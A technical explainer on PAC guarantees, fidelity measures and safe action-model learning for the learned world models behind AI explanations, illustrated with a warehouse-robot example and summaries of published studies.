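# Confidence and PAC guarantees for learned world models used in AI explanations

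## Explanations that rest on a learned model, and what a PAC guarantee says

Many AI systems that plan their own actions can also explain them. A delivery robot might report that it took the long corridor because a door on the short one was shut. Such an explanation usually comes from a world model, which predicts what follows from an action in a given state. Engineers who wrote the world model can check it line by line. A model learned from recorded cases may differ from the system it represents, so an explanation drawn from it can be false even if all the software worked as designed. Computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time learning needs, has a standard way to bound this difference, called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. This is a proof that, with high probability over the data, the learned model errs on only a small share of cases.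 Whether the proof supports a particular explanation is a separate question.

Suppose a warehouse robot has 10 actions, including lifting, carrying and pushing. Its software describes every situation by 20 yes/no facts, such as whether the switch is on, the aisle lights are on, door B is open, or the gripper is empty. The robot lifts a crate and carries it out through door A. A supervisor asks why it did not push the crate through door B, and the robot answers that pushing needs the switch on. Pushing the crate through door B is the foil, which is the alternative that a "why this and not that?" question compares with what was actually done.

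### From samples to a sentence

Four steps lie behind the robot's answer, and an error can enter at any of them.

To collect samples, the software put the robot's simulator into several hundred states, tried a push in each, and recorded the 20 facts together with the outcome. If all those states came from the day shift, the lights were always on, so the data can't show whether pushing works in the dark. The recorded facts may also be wrong, because a classifier, a small learned program, decides from an image or from internal data whether a fact such as "the switch is on" holds. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained such classifiers for a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and reached an average accuracy of 99.46%.

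The software learned an action model from the samples. An action model lists each action's preconditions (facts that must hold for the action to be possible) and effects. A simple way to learn the preconditions of pushing is to start with all 20 facts as candidates and strike out any that was false in a state where a push succeeded. This rule never discards a true precondition if the readings are perfect, but it easily can if they contain errors. Suppose pushing requires a switch to be on, and the classifier misreads an on switch as off 0.54% of the time, independently each time. After 100 successful pushes, the chance of at least one misreading is about 42%, and one is enough to strike out the true precondition. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore replaced the strike-out rule with a gradual one, which lowers a candidate's probability at each contrary reading and drops the candidate only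 when its probability falls below a threshold.

The form of the model can be wrong too. A push might also work when someone holds down an override button, in which case the true rule contains an "or" that a plain list of required facts cannot express. Or the rule might depend on the crate's weight, which is not among the 20 facts. The search in *Bridging the Gap* signals an incomplete vocabulary when no candidate survives, but it misses cases in which a listed fact happens to accompany the real cause and survives in its place.

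The foil fails at the push, so the software next looked for a surviving candidate that was false in that state to use as its claim. Several candidates may qualify, and the basic search of Sreedharan and colleagues returns any one of them. This fits social science findings that people want a selective explanation rather than a full list. If "switch on" and "lights on" both survived the sampling, and both were false that evening, the robot may name the wrong one.

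The wording of the explanation can also mislead. "Pushing needs the switch on" is a general statement about pushing, but the samples may come from a narrow region. Sreedharan and colleagues restrict the region on purpose, because the model only has to be right near the states that the plan and the foil pass through. They generate samples by short random walks from those states. A supervisor who applies the rule in another part of the warehouse goes beyond what the software checked. She may also take the sentence to mean that turning on the switch would have been enough, when the claim was only that it is necessary.

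### A second model beside an exact simulator

A robot with an exact simulator might seem to need none of this. It can run the foil and see what happens.

The robot gets very little information back, though. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes such a simulator as a function that takes a state and an action and returns either the next state or a single failure symbol. For the push through door B, it returns the failure symbol. The robot now has proof that the foil fails but cannot tell the supervisor why, because the input state may be an array of numbers with no entry called "switch". In the *Bridging the Gap* experiments on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the state was the game machine's memory contents. The simulator could establish that walking left at a certain point was fatal. The useful explanation, that moving left requires there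 to be no skull on the left, used a concept that has no label in the memory contents.

Another option is to replay the failed alternative on a screen. Sreedharan and colleagues object that this takes effort to follow and may leave the viewer puzzled, since seeing an action fail does not show which feature of the scene was responsible. They instead learn a second model from the simulator, with facts drawn from the user's own vocabulary. They write it in the style of STRIPS, a classical planning language in which each action has preconditions and effects. STRIPS is more expressive than it looks, since according to the 2024 book it can represent any deterministic goal-directed problem with finitely many states and actions.

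There is some evidence that people benefit from such explanations. In one experiment in *Bridging the Gap*, students played a Sokoban game with the same rule as the warehouse robot's, in which boxes move only once the switch is on. Whenever a player broke the rule, the game restarted and showed an explanation. The 23 players who read which precondition was missing finished in 44 seconds on average. The 25 who saw a saliency map, a picture that highlights the regions most important to an agent's decision, took 134 seconds, although the highlighted regions always included the switch. All the participants were graduate students and the puzzle had a single hidden rule, so the size of the gap should not be taken as typical. Every explanation was also correct, so the experiment did not test how players would treat a false one. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations made from a user's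 own concepts can easily feed that user's confirmation bias, which could make a readable model's errors more persuasive.

So even with an exact simulator, the readable model is still inferred from a finite number of trials. The simulator becomes the target system that this learned model has to match.

If a push sometimes slips and leaves the crate where it was, a list of preconditions is not enough. The usual choice is then a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to next states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The definition and bound below address the simpler question of whether a push is possible at all.

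### The PAC definition, term by term

The definition goes back to Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He wanted to state precisely when a machine can learn a concept without being programmed with it. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the form now in general use. For the robot, the definition has these parts.

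- An instance x is one state, a string of 20 yes/no values. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible states.
- The target concept f is the true rule. f(x) = 1 if a push is possible in state x, and 0 if it is not.
- The sampling distribution D gives the probability with which each state turns up. It can be any distribution, and the learner does not know it. Each sample is an independent draw from D, together with the correct value f(x).
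- The hypothesis class H is the set of rules that the learner may output, for instance "all of the following facts must be true", for every possible choice of facts.
- The tolerance ε is the largest error that the guarantee allows. The error of a learned rule h is the probability that it disagrees with the true rule on a fresh state from the same distribution: Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.
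- The failure probability δ is the chance that the samples were misleading and the error exceeds ε after all.

An algorithm is a PAC learner for a class of target rules if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a rule whose error is at most ε. This must hold for every target rule in the class, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. The sample complexity is the number of samples sufficient to meet this guarantee. Running time also matters, because a learner that needs few samples may still be too slow to be useful.

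Servedio gives a separate reason for each of the two parameters, ε and δ. A learner cannot rule out very rare cases without seeing almost every state, so some error must remain, and ε limits it. Even a large sample can be unrepresentative by bad luck, so the learner cannot be certain to succeed, and δ limits that risk. Valiant used a single number for both purposes, though he remarked that two would be more precise. His definition was also stricter, because it allowed the learned rule to miss a small share of the true cases but never to answer yes where the true answer was no. The strike-out learner also errs only in this direction, because it keeps every true precondition and perhaps some unnecessary ones. It may therefore declare a possible push impossible, but never the reverse.

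Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn of marbles of several types. Someone draws marbles at random and wants to see every type, except possibly some that together make up at most 1% of the urn. For ten types, his formula shows that about 2,900 draws are enough to do this with probability above 99%, whatever the proportions in the urn. The sample may well miss a rare type, which hardly matters to someone who will keep drawing at random. It matters a great deal if someone asks about that type, and questions to a robot tend to be about unusual events.

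The PAC guarantee holds only if the model is learned and used on the same distribution D. Servedio compares a learner that faces a different distribution to an animal that has learned in the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest. This can happen in an explanation system, where the software may sample ordinary working states while supervisors ask about states in which something went wrong. Such a difference between the cases sampled for the guarantee and the cases in which the explanation is used is called distribution shift, and under it ε no longer applies.

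The meaning of ε also differs between fields. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) defines an (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm as one that outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. This guarantee concerns how well the robot acts, but a robot can act almost optimally and still have a poor model of actions it never has reason to take, and foils are often actions of that sort.

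### The bound for a finite class

When a finite hypothesis class H contains the true rule, the number of samples needed can be derived with a short argument. The learner only has to output a rule in H that agrees with every sample.

Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random sample with probability below 1 − ε. It agrees with m independent samples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the size of the class, and the chance that at least one of several events occurs is no larger than the sum of their chances (the union bound). So the probability that any bad rule agrees with all m samples is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

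m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many samples, every rule with an error above ε contradicts at least one sample, with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, any rule that fits all the samples has an error of at most ε.

A precondition list for the robot's push action is some subset of the 20 facts, so |H| = 2^20 and ln |H| = 13.86. With ε = δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.00, and 16.86 divided by 0.05 is 337.2, so the software needs 338 samples. The strike-out learner meets the condition of the argument because its list contains all the true preconditions and therefore rejects every state in which a push failed, and by construction the list accepts every state in which a push succeeded.

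A sample of 338 is remarkably small beside a million possible states and a million candidate rules. Changing the inputs shows where the cost lies:

| Change | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Base case: 20 facts, ε = δ = 0.05 | 338 |
| δ = 0.001 instead of 0.05 | 416 |
| ε = 0.01 instead of 0.05 | 1,686 |
| 40 facts instead of 20 | 615 |
| Preconditions may also require a fact to be false (3^20 rules) | 500 |
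| Any rule whatever over the 20 facts | about 14.5 million |

Reducing the failure probability fifty-fold adds fewer than 80 samples, whereas reducing the tolerance five-fold multiplies the number by five. The last row shows the effect of the hypothesis class. If pushing might depend on the 20 facts in any way, the class has 2^1,048,576 members, and the bound requires about fourteen times as many samples as there are states. The guarantee needs only 338 samples because it assumes that the rule is a plain list, and the samples do not by themselves establish that assumption.

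A small sample complexity is also not always enough in practice. Servedio points out that the argument covers any finite class, however rich, but that finding a rule that agrees with all the samples can be computationally hard. Finding such a rule is trivial for precondition lists.

The number 338 therefore depends on several assumptions: the draws are independent, the distribution stays the same later, the readings are correct, and the class contains the true rule. A log of one long shift violates independence because each state resembles the one before. Steier's advice for reinforcement learning also applies here: verify the assumptions before applying any PAC guarantee. Extensions of the bound cover whole action models, and testing a finished model on held-out data can estimate its error without assuming that the class contains the true rule.

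### Three claims about 95 per cent

With ε = δ = 0.05, the figure 95% appears twice in the guarantee, as 1 − ε and as 1 − δ, and readers of an explanation are apt to infer a third that the guarantee does not include.

"The model is right in 95% of cases" is a statement about ε. It means that one trained model correctly predicts whether a push is possible in, on average, at least 95 of every 100 states drawn from D. The 95% refers to these predictions, not to explanations.

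"The procedure succeeds in 95% of runs" is a statement about δ. If 1,000 identical robots each drew their own 338 samples and learned their own model, on average at least 950 would end up with a model within the tolerance. The guarantee doesn't show which ones. Once a robot has drawn its samples, its model is either within the tolerance or outside it, so δ describes the method rather than that particular model. Together, the tolerance and δ bound only prediction error. Before any sampling, the chance that the procedure will yield a model that mispredicts the next state is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%.

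The supervisor would like to know the probability, such as 95%, that the claim "pushing needs the switch on" is true given the data that came in. This is a posterior probability. Computing it requires a prior probability for the claim and a way to work out how likely the data would be if the claim were false, neither of which the PAC guarantee uses.

Suppose that 100 of the robot's 338 trial pushes succeeded, and that both the switch and the aisle lights were on in all 100, so the learner keeps both facts as preconditions. Suppose also that the switch is on in half of all states and the lights in 99.9% of them. If the switch had nothing to do with pushing, the chance of finding it on in all 100 successes would be less than one in 10^30. For the lights, the same chance is about 90%. The data are therefore overwhelming evidence that the switch matters and almost no evidence that the lights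 do, yet ε and δ are the same for both claims. If the lights are in fact irrelevant, the extra precondition does not violate the guarantee, because it can cause a wrong prediction only when the lights are off, in at most 0.1% of states. But if they are off on the evening of the supervisor's question, the robot could wrongly tell her that pushing needs them on, even though its model is well within its tolerance.

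The same effect appears with real classifiers. The search in *Bridging the Gap* found the correct precondition for every foil tested. For one foil in Montezuma's Revenge, however, it gave that precondition a probability of only 0.511, because the fact held in so many states that its presence at each success was weak evidence. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues say that "loose" PAC guarantees are available for a whole learned model. For a single component, they instead compute a posterior probability with a Bayesian formula that accounts for how common the fact is.

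## Choosing what the model must match and measuring the error

The PAC definition assumes a true rule f and a way to count errors against it. The builder of an explanation system must choose both, and a careless choice can make a proof or test score irrelevant to the user's question.

### Which system the explanation is about

When a supervisor asks why a robot did not push a crate, the question may be about the warehouse, the robot's planning or the robot's habits, and each has a different target system. If the target is the environment, the learned model must predict what a push would have done. If the target is the robot's internal model, the learned model must reproduce the rules the robot plans with, including any that are wrong. If the target is the robot's behaviour, the learned model must predict which action the robot picks, regardless of how the robot picks it.

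Suppose an electrician bypassed the switch last week, so pushes now work whether it is on or off, but nobody updated the planner. The explanation "I did not push because pushing needs the switch on" is then true of the robot's internal model but false of the warehouse. An engineer looking for the fault needs this explanation, but a supervisor who only wants the crate moved would walk to the switch unnecessarily. A model of behaviour can also contain a rule that exists in neither the planner nor the warehouse. For example, "The robot pushes only in lit aisles" may fit every recorded decision simply because the schedule never sent the robot to push in a dark one.

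A small change in wording can make the target clear. "The push would have failed because…" is about the environment, while "I expected the push to fail because…" is about the robot's own model.

An agent can perform well even when its internal model is badly wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined agents that encode each observation as a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how the list changes after an action. They call such a model faithful if no two states share an encoding and if, for every state and action, encoding the state and then applying the learned prediction gives the same result as letting the real transition happen and then encoding the outcome. On three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, none of the three kinds of agent solved any of them with a faithful model, but DreamerV3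 and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards. With camera images as input, the predicted motion of the cart and pole diverged from the real motion within 30 control steps (0.6 seconds).

An explanation drawn from such a model could describe the agent's predictions correctly but be wrong about the pole. It might also fail to explain the agent's choices. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that the parts of the network that choose actions may hold information that makes up for the faulty predictions.

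### Five ways to measure the error

Once the target is settled, the designer needs a measure of disagreement. Each of the five below suits a different question.

| Measure | What it compares | Question it serves |
|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction error | Predicted and actual result of one action | Would the push have worked? |
| Difference between distributions | Predicted and actual probability of each result | How likely was the crate to slip? |
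| Difference in plan value | Predicted and actual cost or reward of a whole plan | Was the long route really quicker? |
| Recovery of structure | Learned and true preconditions and effects | What does a push need? |
| Share of changed explanations | Answers drawn from the learned and from the true model | How often is the stated reason wrong? |

If a push moves the crate 80% of the time and the model predicts 90%, a test that checks only the most likely outcome misses the error, because the model still gets that outcome right. The error matters to a supervisor who asks about risk. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, is 0.1.

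For plan value, the error must be small relative to the gap between the plan and the foil. Suppose the model predicts 12 minutes for the chosen route and 15 for the alternative. If each estimate is off by at most one minute, the chosen route is quicker, but with errors of up to two minutes the order may be reversed, and the explanation "I took this route because it was quicker" may be false. Errors also accumulate over the steps of a plan, so a small one-step error does not guarantee a small error in value.

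Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, found only a loose connection between a world model's one-step prediction error and its planning success. They continued to train a published model on a block-pushing task and tested it after each pass through the data. The first pass cut one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94.4%. Over the fifteen saved versions from that point on (five passes in each of three training runs), error kept falling while success stayed flat, with a correlation of −0.010 between the two. In a navigation task, a 93% cut in error brought no detectable gain in success. With only 50 test trajectories per evaluation, they could not detect differences below about 4 to 7 percentage points and may have missed a small benefit.

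Data from a competent agent contain few of the actions that foils involve. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measure how well a model predicts the effect of changing an action. They run a simulator twice from the same state, once with the original action and once with a slightly altered one, and compare the real change in outcome, Δ, with the change that the model predicts, Δ̂. The score is ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖, so zero is perfect. A model trained on expert demonstrations and one trained on demonstrations with random noise added to the actions had similar errors in predicted state, but the second was about 16% more accurate about the effect of altered actions when pushing a cube and about 48% more accurate when inserting a peg. These are early results from two tasks with small alterations, and a foil such as "use the other door" is a far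 larger change. Still, the training and test data for a model that will answer "why not?" questions should include actions the agent has not tried.

The share of changed explanations is the measure closest to what users care about. Developers take a set of realistic questions, answer each with the learned model and again with the true one, and count the disagreements. When several preconditions fail at once, two different answers can both be correct, so the count should include only answers that name a reason absent from the true model. This measure requires access to the true model, so it is usually limited to simulators and test domains with published rules.

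### The held-out test

All of these measures involve an average over cases, which a finite sample can only estimate. When a tester can mark the model right or wrong on each case, a simple bound on the average error holds for any model, from a list of preconditions to a neural network. The model must be fixed before the test, and the cases must be fresh, independent draws from the distribution of interest.

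If the robot's model has a true error rate above 5%, the chance that it predicts 59 fresh cases correctly is below 0.95^59, or 4.85%. So if it passes all 59, the developer can state with 95% confidence that it is wrong in at most 5% of cases. In general, after n cases without an error, the developer can state with confidence 1 − δ that the error rate is at most ε if (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ. The learning bound needed 338 samples for the same ε and δ because it had to account for every bad rule in a class of a million at once, whereas the held-out test concerns one finished model.

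A model that makes some errors can still pass a larger test. If k of the n cases are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is the value p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer errors equals δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. One error in 59 gives a limit of about 7.8%. To support "at most 5% wrong" at 95% confidence, the developer needs 93 cases if one is wrong, 124 if two are and 208 if five are. She must fix the number of cases in advance, because the limit doesn't hold if she keeps drawing cases until the result looks good. For errors measured on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder formula, adds √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) to the observed average. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this adds 0.039.

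Reusing the test data quickly weakens the guarantee. Suppose a team tries 20 models on the same 59 cases and keeps one that passes. If every model is wrong slightly more than 5% of the time, and the models fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. If the team listed the models beforehand, it can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of models, which raises the requirement from 59 cases to 117. This correction doesn't work if an engineer studies the failures and repairs the model, because the repaired model depends on the test cases and has to be tested on new ones.

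A case in this test can be a question from a real supervisor instead of a state, with the explanation checked against the true rules or an experiment in the simulator. If the reasons given for 59 such questions were all correct, the test would directly support "at most 5% of explanations are wrong" for questions of that kind. This is much closer to what the supervisor wants than a score on predicted pushes, and the only extra work is establishing the true reasons.

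### Fidelity to a policy, overall and near one case

If the simpler model must match the agent's behaviour, the usual measure is the share of states in which both choose the same action. *ReShap* (2026) defines its fidelity score this way, with the original policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) as the ground truth.

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) report such scores in *xSRL* for explanations of reinforcement learning agents. Their system summarises an agent as a graph in which each node groups similar states and each edge is an action with its probability. Each node also includes estimates of future reward and of the risk of breaking a safety rule. They ran each agent for about 2,000 time steps in a simulated navigation task with obstacles and averaged the scores over five graphs per agent. The graphs predicted 63.4% of an ordinary agent's actions. They predicted 42.8% when an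 attack at a 50% rate forced the agent into harmful actions in risky states, and between 31.7% and 34.25% for three agents with added safety mechanisms.

Even at the best of these figures, more than a third of the predicted actions were wrong. Shefin and colleagues give no intervals and no score for always guessing the most common action. With 2,000 independent steps, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way, but neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the real margin is wider. The drop under attack is probably too large to be due to chance. Shefin and colleagues attribute it to less consistent actions. It does not come from applying an old summary to new behaviour, because each agent had its own graphs. They also state in their introduction that the error in the risk estimates is below 33.5%, but their results show this for only one of the five agents. For the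 other four, the error ranged from 43.1% to 62.8%.

In user studies with 270 participants, people using *xSRL* correctly answered 77.4% of questions about the agents with safety mechanisms, even though the graphs predicted these agents' actions worst. Quiz scores are therefore no substitute for measuring fidelity.

All these action scores are global averages over everything the agent did, but a single explanation concerns a small region. If night makes up 5% of the sampled states, a model with an overall error of 2% can be wrong in 40% of night states and perfect by day. Cheung and He found a milder disparity in their block-pushing task. Before the extra training, planning succeeded in 90% of cases overall, but in 80% where the training data were sparse and 100% where they were dense.

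Local fidelity measures agreement near the case being explained. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for instance, generates points around one input and computes R², the share of the variation in the original model's predictions that the simpler model accounts for. The result depends on how the developer defines the neighbourhood, and almost any model can score well if the neighbourhood is small enough. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the definition of the neighbourhood, the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit, and the regions where the global model is unreliable. For the robot, a sensible neighbourhood is the set of states near the plan and the foil. The developer can run the 59-case test separately on those states, but a pass then applies only to them.

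The opposite extreme is to require the simpler model to agree with the original on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that achieve this for some kinds of model. One replaces a collection of decision trees with a single equivalent tree, but finding the smallest such tree is computationally hard. Exact agreement also requires full access to the original model, which isn't available for a physical warehouse.

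### Equal accuracy, different reasons

As with the aisle lights earlier, a very low error, global or local, may not show which fact an action depends on. Suppose a small light beside the switch turns green when the switch is on, and that "switch on" and "light green" agree in all but 0.1% of sampled states, where the bulb has failed. One learned model makes "switch on" a precondition of pushing, and another uses "light green" instead. If the first is exactly right, the second is wrong in at most 0.1% of states and will pass a 59-case test at least 94% of the time. A tester would need 2,995 random cases for a 95% chance of drawing at least one state in which the two facts differ. A supervisor who is told "pushing needs the light green" may replace the bulb, only to find that the crate still won't move.

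An experimenter with a simulator can set the switch on and the light off, then try one push. When nobody can vary these facts separately, the two causes are confounded, and more data of the same kind may never be enough to distinguish them.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of accuracy without structure. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

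They then built two tests that such a program would fail. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two move sequences that lead to the same situation. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different situations, and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal in one and illegal in the other. They applied both tests to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. On the compression test, where 1 is perfect, a network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, one trained on shortest routes with simulated traffic variation scored 0.05, and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. A street map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets with impossible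 directions and flyovers that do not exist.

The errors appeared when detours took the networks off their usual routes. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% of turns replaced, it was 6%. A foil is much like a detour, because a question about a street not taken also takes the network off its usual routes. The random-walk network, which was trained on more varied routes, still completed 51% of journeys with 75% of turns replaced. These tests need a known set of states and fixed rules for moving between them, so a developer can use them on a map or a board game but not on an unmapped warehouse.

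In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a model handles a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The formula differed for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law of gravitation. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time. One could object that the extra training changes the network, so the result shows how it generalises and is only indirect evidence of how it predicted orbits.

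Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the earlier work split each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, which left out the information that neighbouring positions are close together. With continuous coordinates and some noise in training, the result depended on how many past positions the network received. When it received two, its internal values encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it received 100, they encoded the shape of the ellipse instead (about 0.998, against 0.9 for force). Both networks were trained on the same kind of orbits, and the one that encoded ellipses predicted better, so choosing the more accurate model would have meant choosing the geometric account over the one based on force. The geometric account is true, but it can't be used to work out what would happen if the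 sun were heavier.

### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

Finding force or ellipses among a network's internal values shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. This is the difference between behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can judge from the explanation and behaviour alone, and mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that the stated reason produced the action.

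Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define a behavioural and a mechanistic test of faithfulness for driving systems that write out their reasoning before they steer. The behavioural test checks whether the description fits the camera image, the justification fits the description, the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. In the mechanistic test, someone edits the written reasoning, for example by replacing "keep lane" with "turn right", and the car's planned path must then turn right. Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful system always passes the behavioural checks if the checks make no mistakes. A system can also pass them without being mechanistically faithful, because it can compute its path directly from the image and separately write reasoning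 that is consistent with that path.

One study provides some evidence that this happens. It compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes, one from before and one from after training that rewarded better driving. The later version often drove better even where an annotator judged its reasoning unchanged or worse. The comparison is small and cannot establish what the model computes, but it gives little support to the idea that the written reasons control the car.

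The mechanistic test is easy if the warehouse robot plans from an explicit list of rules. An engineer deletes "switch on" from the preconditions of pushing, changes nothing else and reruns the planner. If the robot still doesn't push, the switch was not the whole reason and may not have been a reason at all. With a neural policy, the engineer would first have to find where the network represents the switch.

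When a model's internals are closed, altering its input gives partial evidence. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether an open language model can explain a closed one. They deleted one sentence at a time from 3,270 reading-comprehension prompts and recorded how much each deletion shifted the answer. Across pairs of eleven models, the median agreement (squared correlation) was 0.72 on answers but only 0.45 on the effects of deletions. Part of the higher figure reflects agreement on the right answer, and the gap narrowed or reversed once they accounted for this. Among the open models, attention patterns, an internal signal that people often read as importance, had a median agreement of about 0.90 but barely predicted which deletions mattered. Establishing mechanistic faithfulness therefore requires changing a model's internals and checking what the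 model then does, as well as inspecting them.

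## Guarantees for learned action models

When a warehouse robot plans from an explicit list of preconditions and effects, its reasons can be read from that list, but the list may not match the warehouse. Safe action model learning, a family of algorithms that learn such lists from recorded runs, comes with unusually strong proofs. These proofs are about plans, so the reasons read from a model can be false even if the model meets every guarantee.

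### Learning from successful runs

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider settings in which an action must never fail, such as a team of tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient. The learner cannot experiment in these settings, so it receives only trajectories of successful runs, for instance from a robot under manual control. The trajectories include every fact in every state. Stern and Juba also assume that an action always has the same effects and that its preconditions are a plain list of facts, each required to be true or required to be false.

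The learner cuts each trajectory into triplets of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. It uses all the triplets for pushing to derive limits on what pushing can require and change.

- **Preconditions.** The strike-out rule, now applied to false facts as well as true ones, gives the upper limit, which is the intersection of all the states before a push. The lower limit is the empty list, because successes alone never rule out that pushing requires nothing at all.
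- **Effects.** Any fact that changed during a push must be an effect, so the observed changes together form a lower limit. Every effect also holds after every push, so the intersection of the states after a push is an upper limit.

The learned model combines the longest possible list of preconditions with the shortest possible list of effects. Suppose door B was open before and after every recorded push. The data do not show whether pushing requires the door to be open, opens it, or does neither. The model then lists "door B open" as a precondition but not as an effect.

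Stern and Juba call a model safe if, whenever it permits an action in a state, the action is possible there and leads to exactly the state the model predicts. Their proof has two parts. First, the learned preconditions include all the true ones, so the action is possible in any state that satisfies them. Second, every effect in the model is real, so a prediction could only be wrong by omitting a real effect. For example, the model may omit that pushing opens door B. This happens only if door B was already open before every recorded push, which makes "door B open" a learned precondition. The model therefore permits a push only when door B is already open, so the omission doesn't make the prediction wrong.

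Each step of a plan leads to the predicted state, so every plan that reaches the goal in the model also reaches it in the warehouse. This argument does not use ε or δ. If the assumptions hold, the plans are certain to work, regardless of how many trajectories the learner saw.

### How many trajectories are enough

A learner with no trajectories at all is perfectly safe, because its model contains no actions. Theorem 2 of Stern and Juba therefore bounds how often the model is too cautious to be useful. It assumes that someone draws problems, each with a start, a goal and a successful trajectory, independently from a fixed distribution. Here ε is the share of solvable problems for which the learned model contains no plan, and δ is the chance that the sampled trajectories were too unrepresentative to achieve this. With |A| actions and |X| facts that take at most d values each, it suffices to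 observe

m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

trajectories. The warehouse robot has 10 actions and 20 yes/no facts, so d = 2. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 138.6 and the second is 28.64, which gives 3,971 trajectories.

The proof divides ε between two ways of missing a plan. One is that the plan needs an action that is missing from the training trajectories. An action is common if it occurs in at least ε/(2|A|) of trajectories, which is 0.5% for the robot. The rarer actions together affect at most ε/2 of problems, and with probability at least 1 − δ/2 the training trajectories include every common action.

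The plan may also need an action in a state that the learned preconditions wrongly exclude. Suppose a set of preconditions would exclude some step in more than ε/2 of trajectories. The learner can end up with that set only if none of its m training trajectories contains such a step, which has probability at most (1 − ε/2)^m. Stern and Juba multiply this by the number of possible sets, as in the bound for a finite class, and get a result below δ/2. When neither problem arises, the model permits every step of the trajectory that originally solved the new problem, so a planner with enough time can find at least that solution.

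This proof slightly undercounts the possible precondition lists. It allows two options for each yes/no fact, required true or required false, but a fact may also be absent from the list. With three options per fact, the same argument requires 4,469 trajectories instead of 3,971.

### Safe for planning, false as an explanation

The theorem does not guarantee that the learned model is correct, and Stern and Juba state that no finite number of trajectories can guarantee this in general. In their example, a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package there, drives to C and unloads it. From this one trajectory, the learner concludes that driving from A to B requires the package to be at B. Every plan made with this model works. But if someone asks why the truck did not drive to B when the package was at C, the answer based on the model is "because the package was not at B", which is false. A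 second trajectory removes the mistake only because the package happens to be somewhere else in it.

The direction of the model's errors determines which statements a robot can safely draw from it:

| Statement drawn from a safe model | Can it be false? |
|---|---|
| "This plan will work" | No |
| "Pushing makes p true" | No |
| "Pushing does not need p" | No |
| "Pushing needs p" | Yes |
| "The push would have failed" | Yes |
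| "No plan exists" | Yes |

The statements in the lower half answer "why not?" questions. Records of successful runs can prove that a fact is unnecessary, but never that it is necessary. They can still make one precondition far more probable than another, as with the switch and the aisle lights, but safety does not depend on this difference in probability, and the algorithm does not compute it.

A better algorithm would not remove the superfluous preconditions either. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, prove that the 2017 learner's model permits every action that any other provably safe model learned from the same data would permit. A fact that held at every recorded push may be a real precondition, and a learner that dropped it would risk a failed push. They also show that agreement with the data does not make a model safe. A model with all the right effects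 but no preconditions agrees with every recorded successful trajectory, yet it permits actions that fail.

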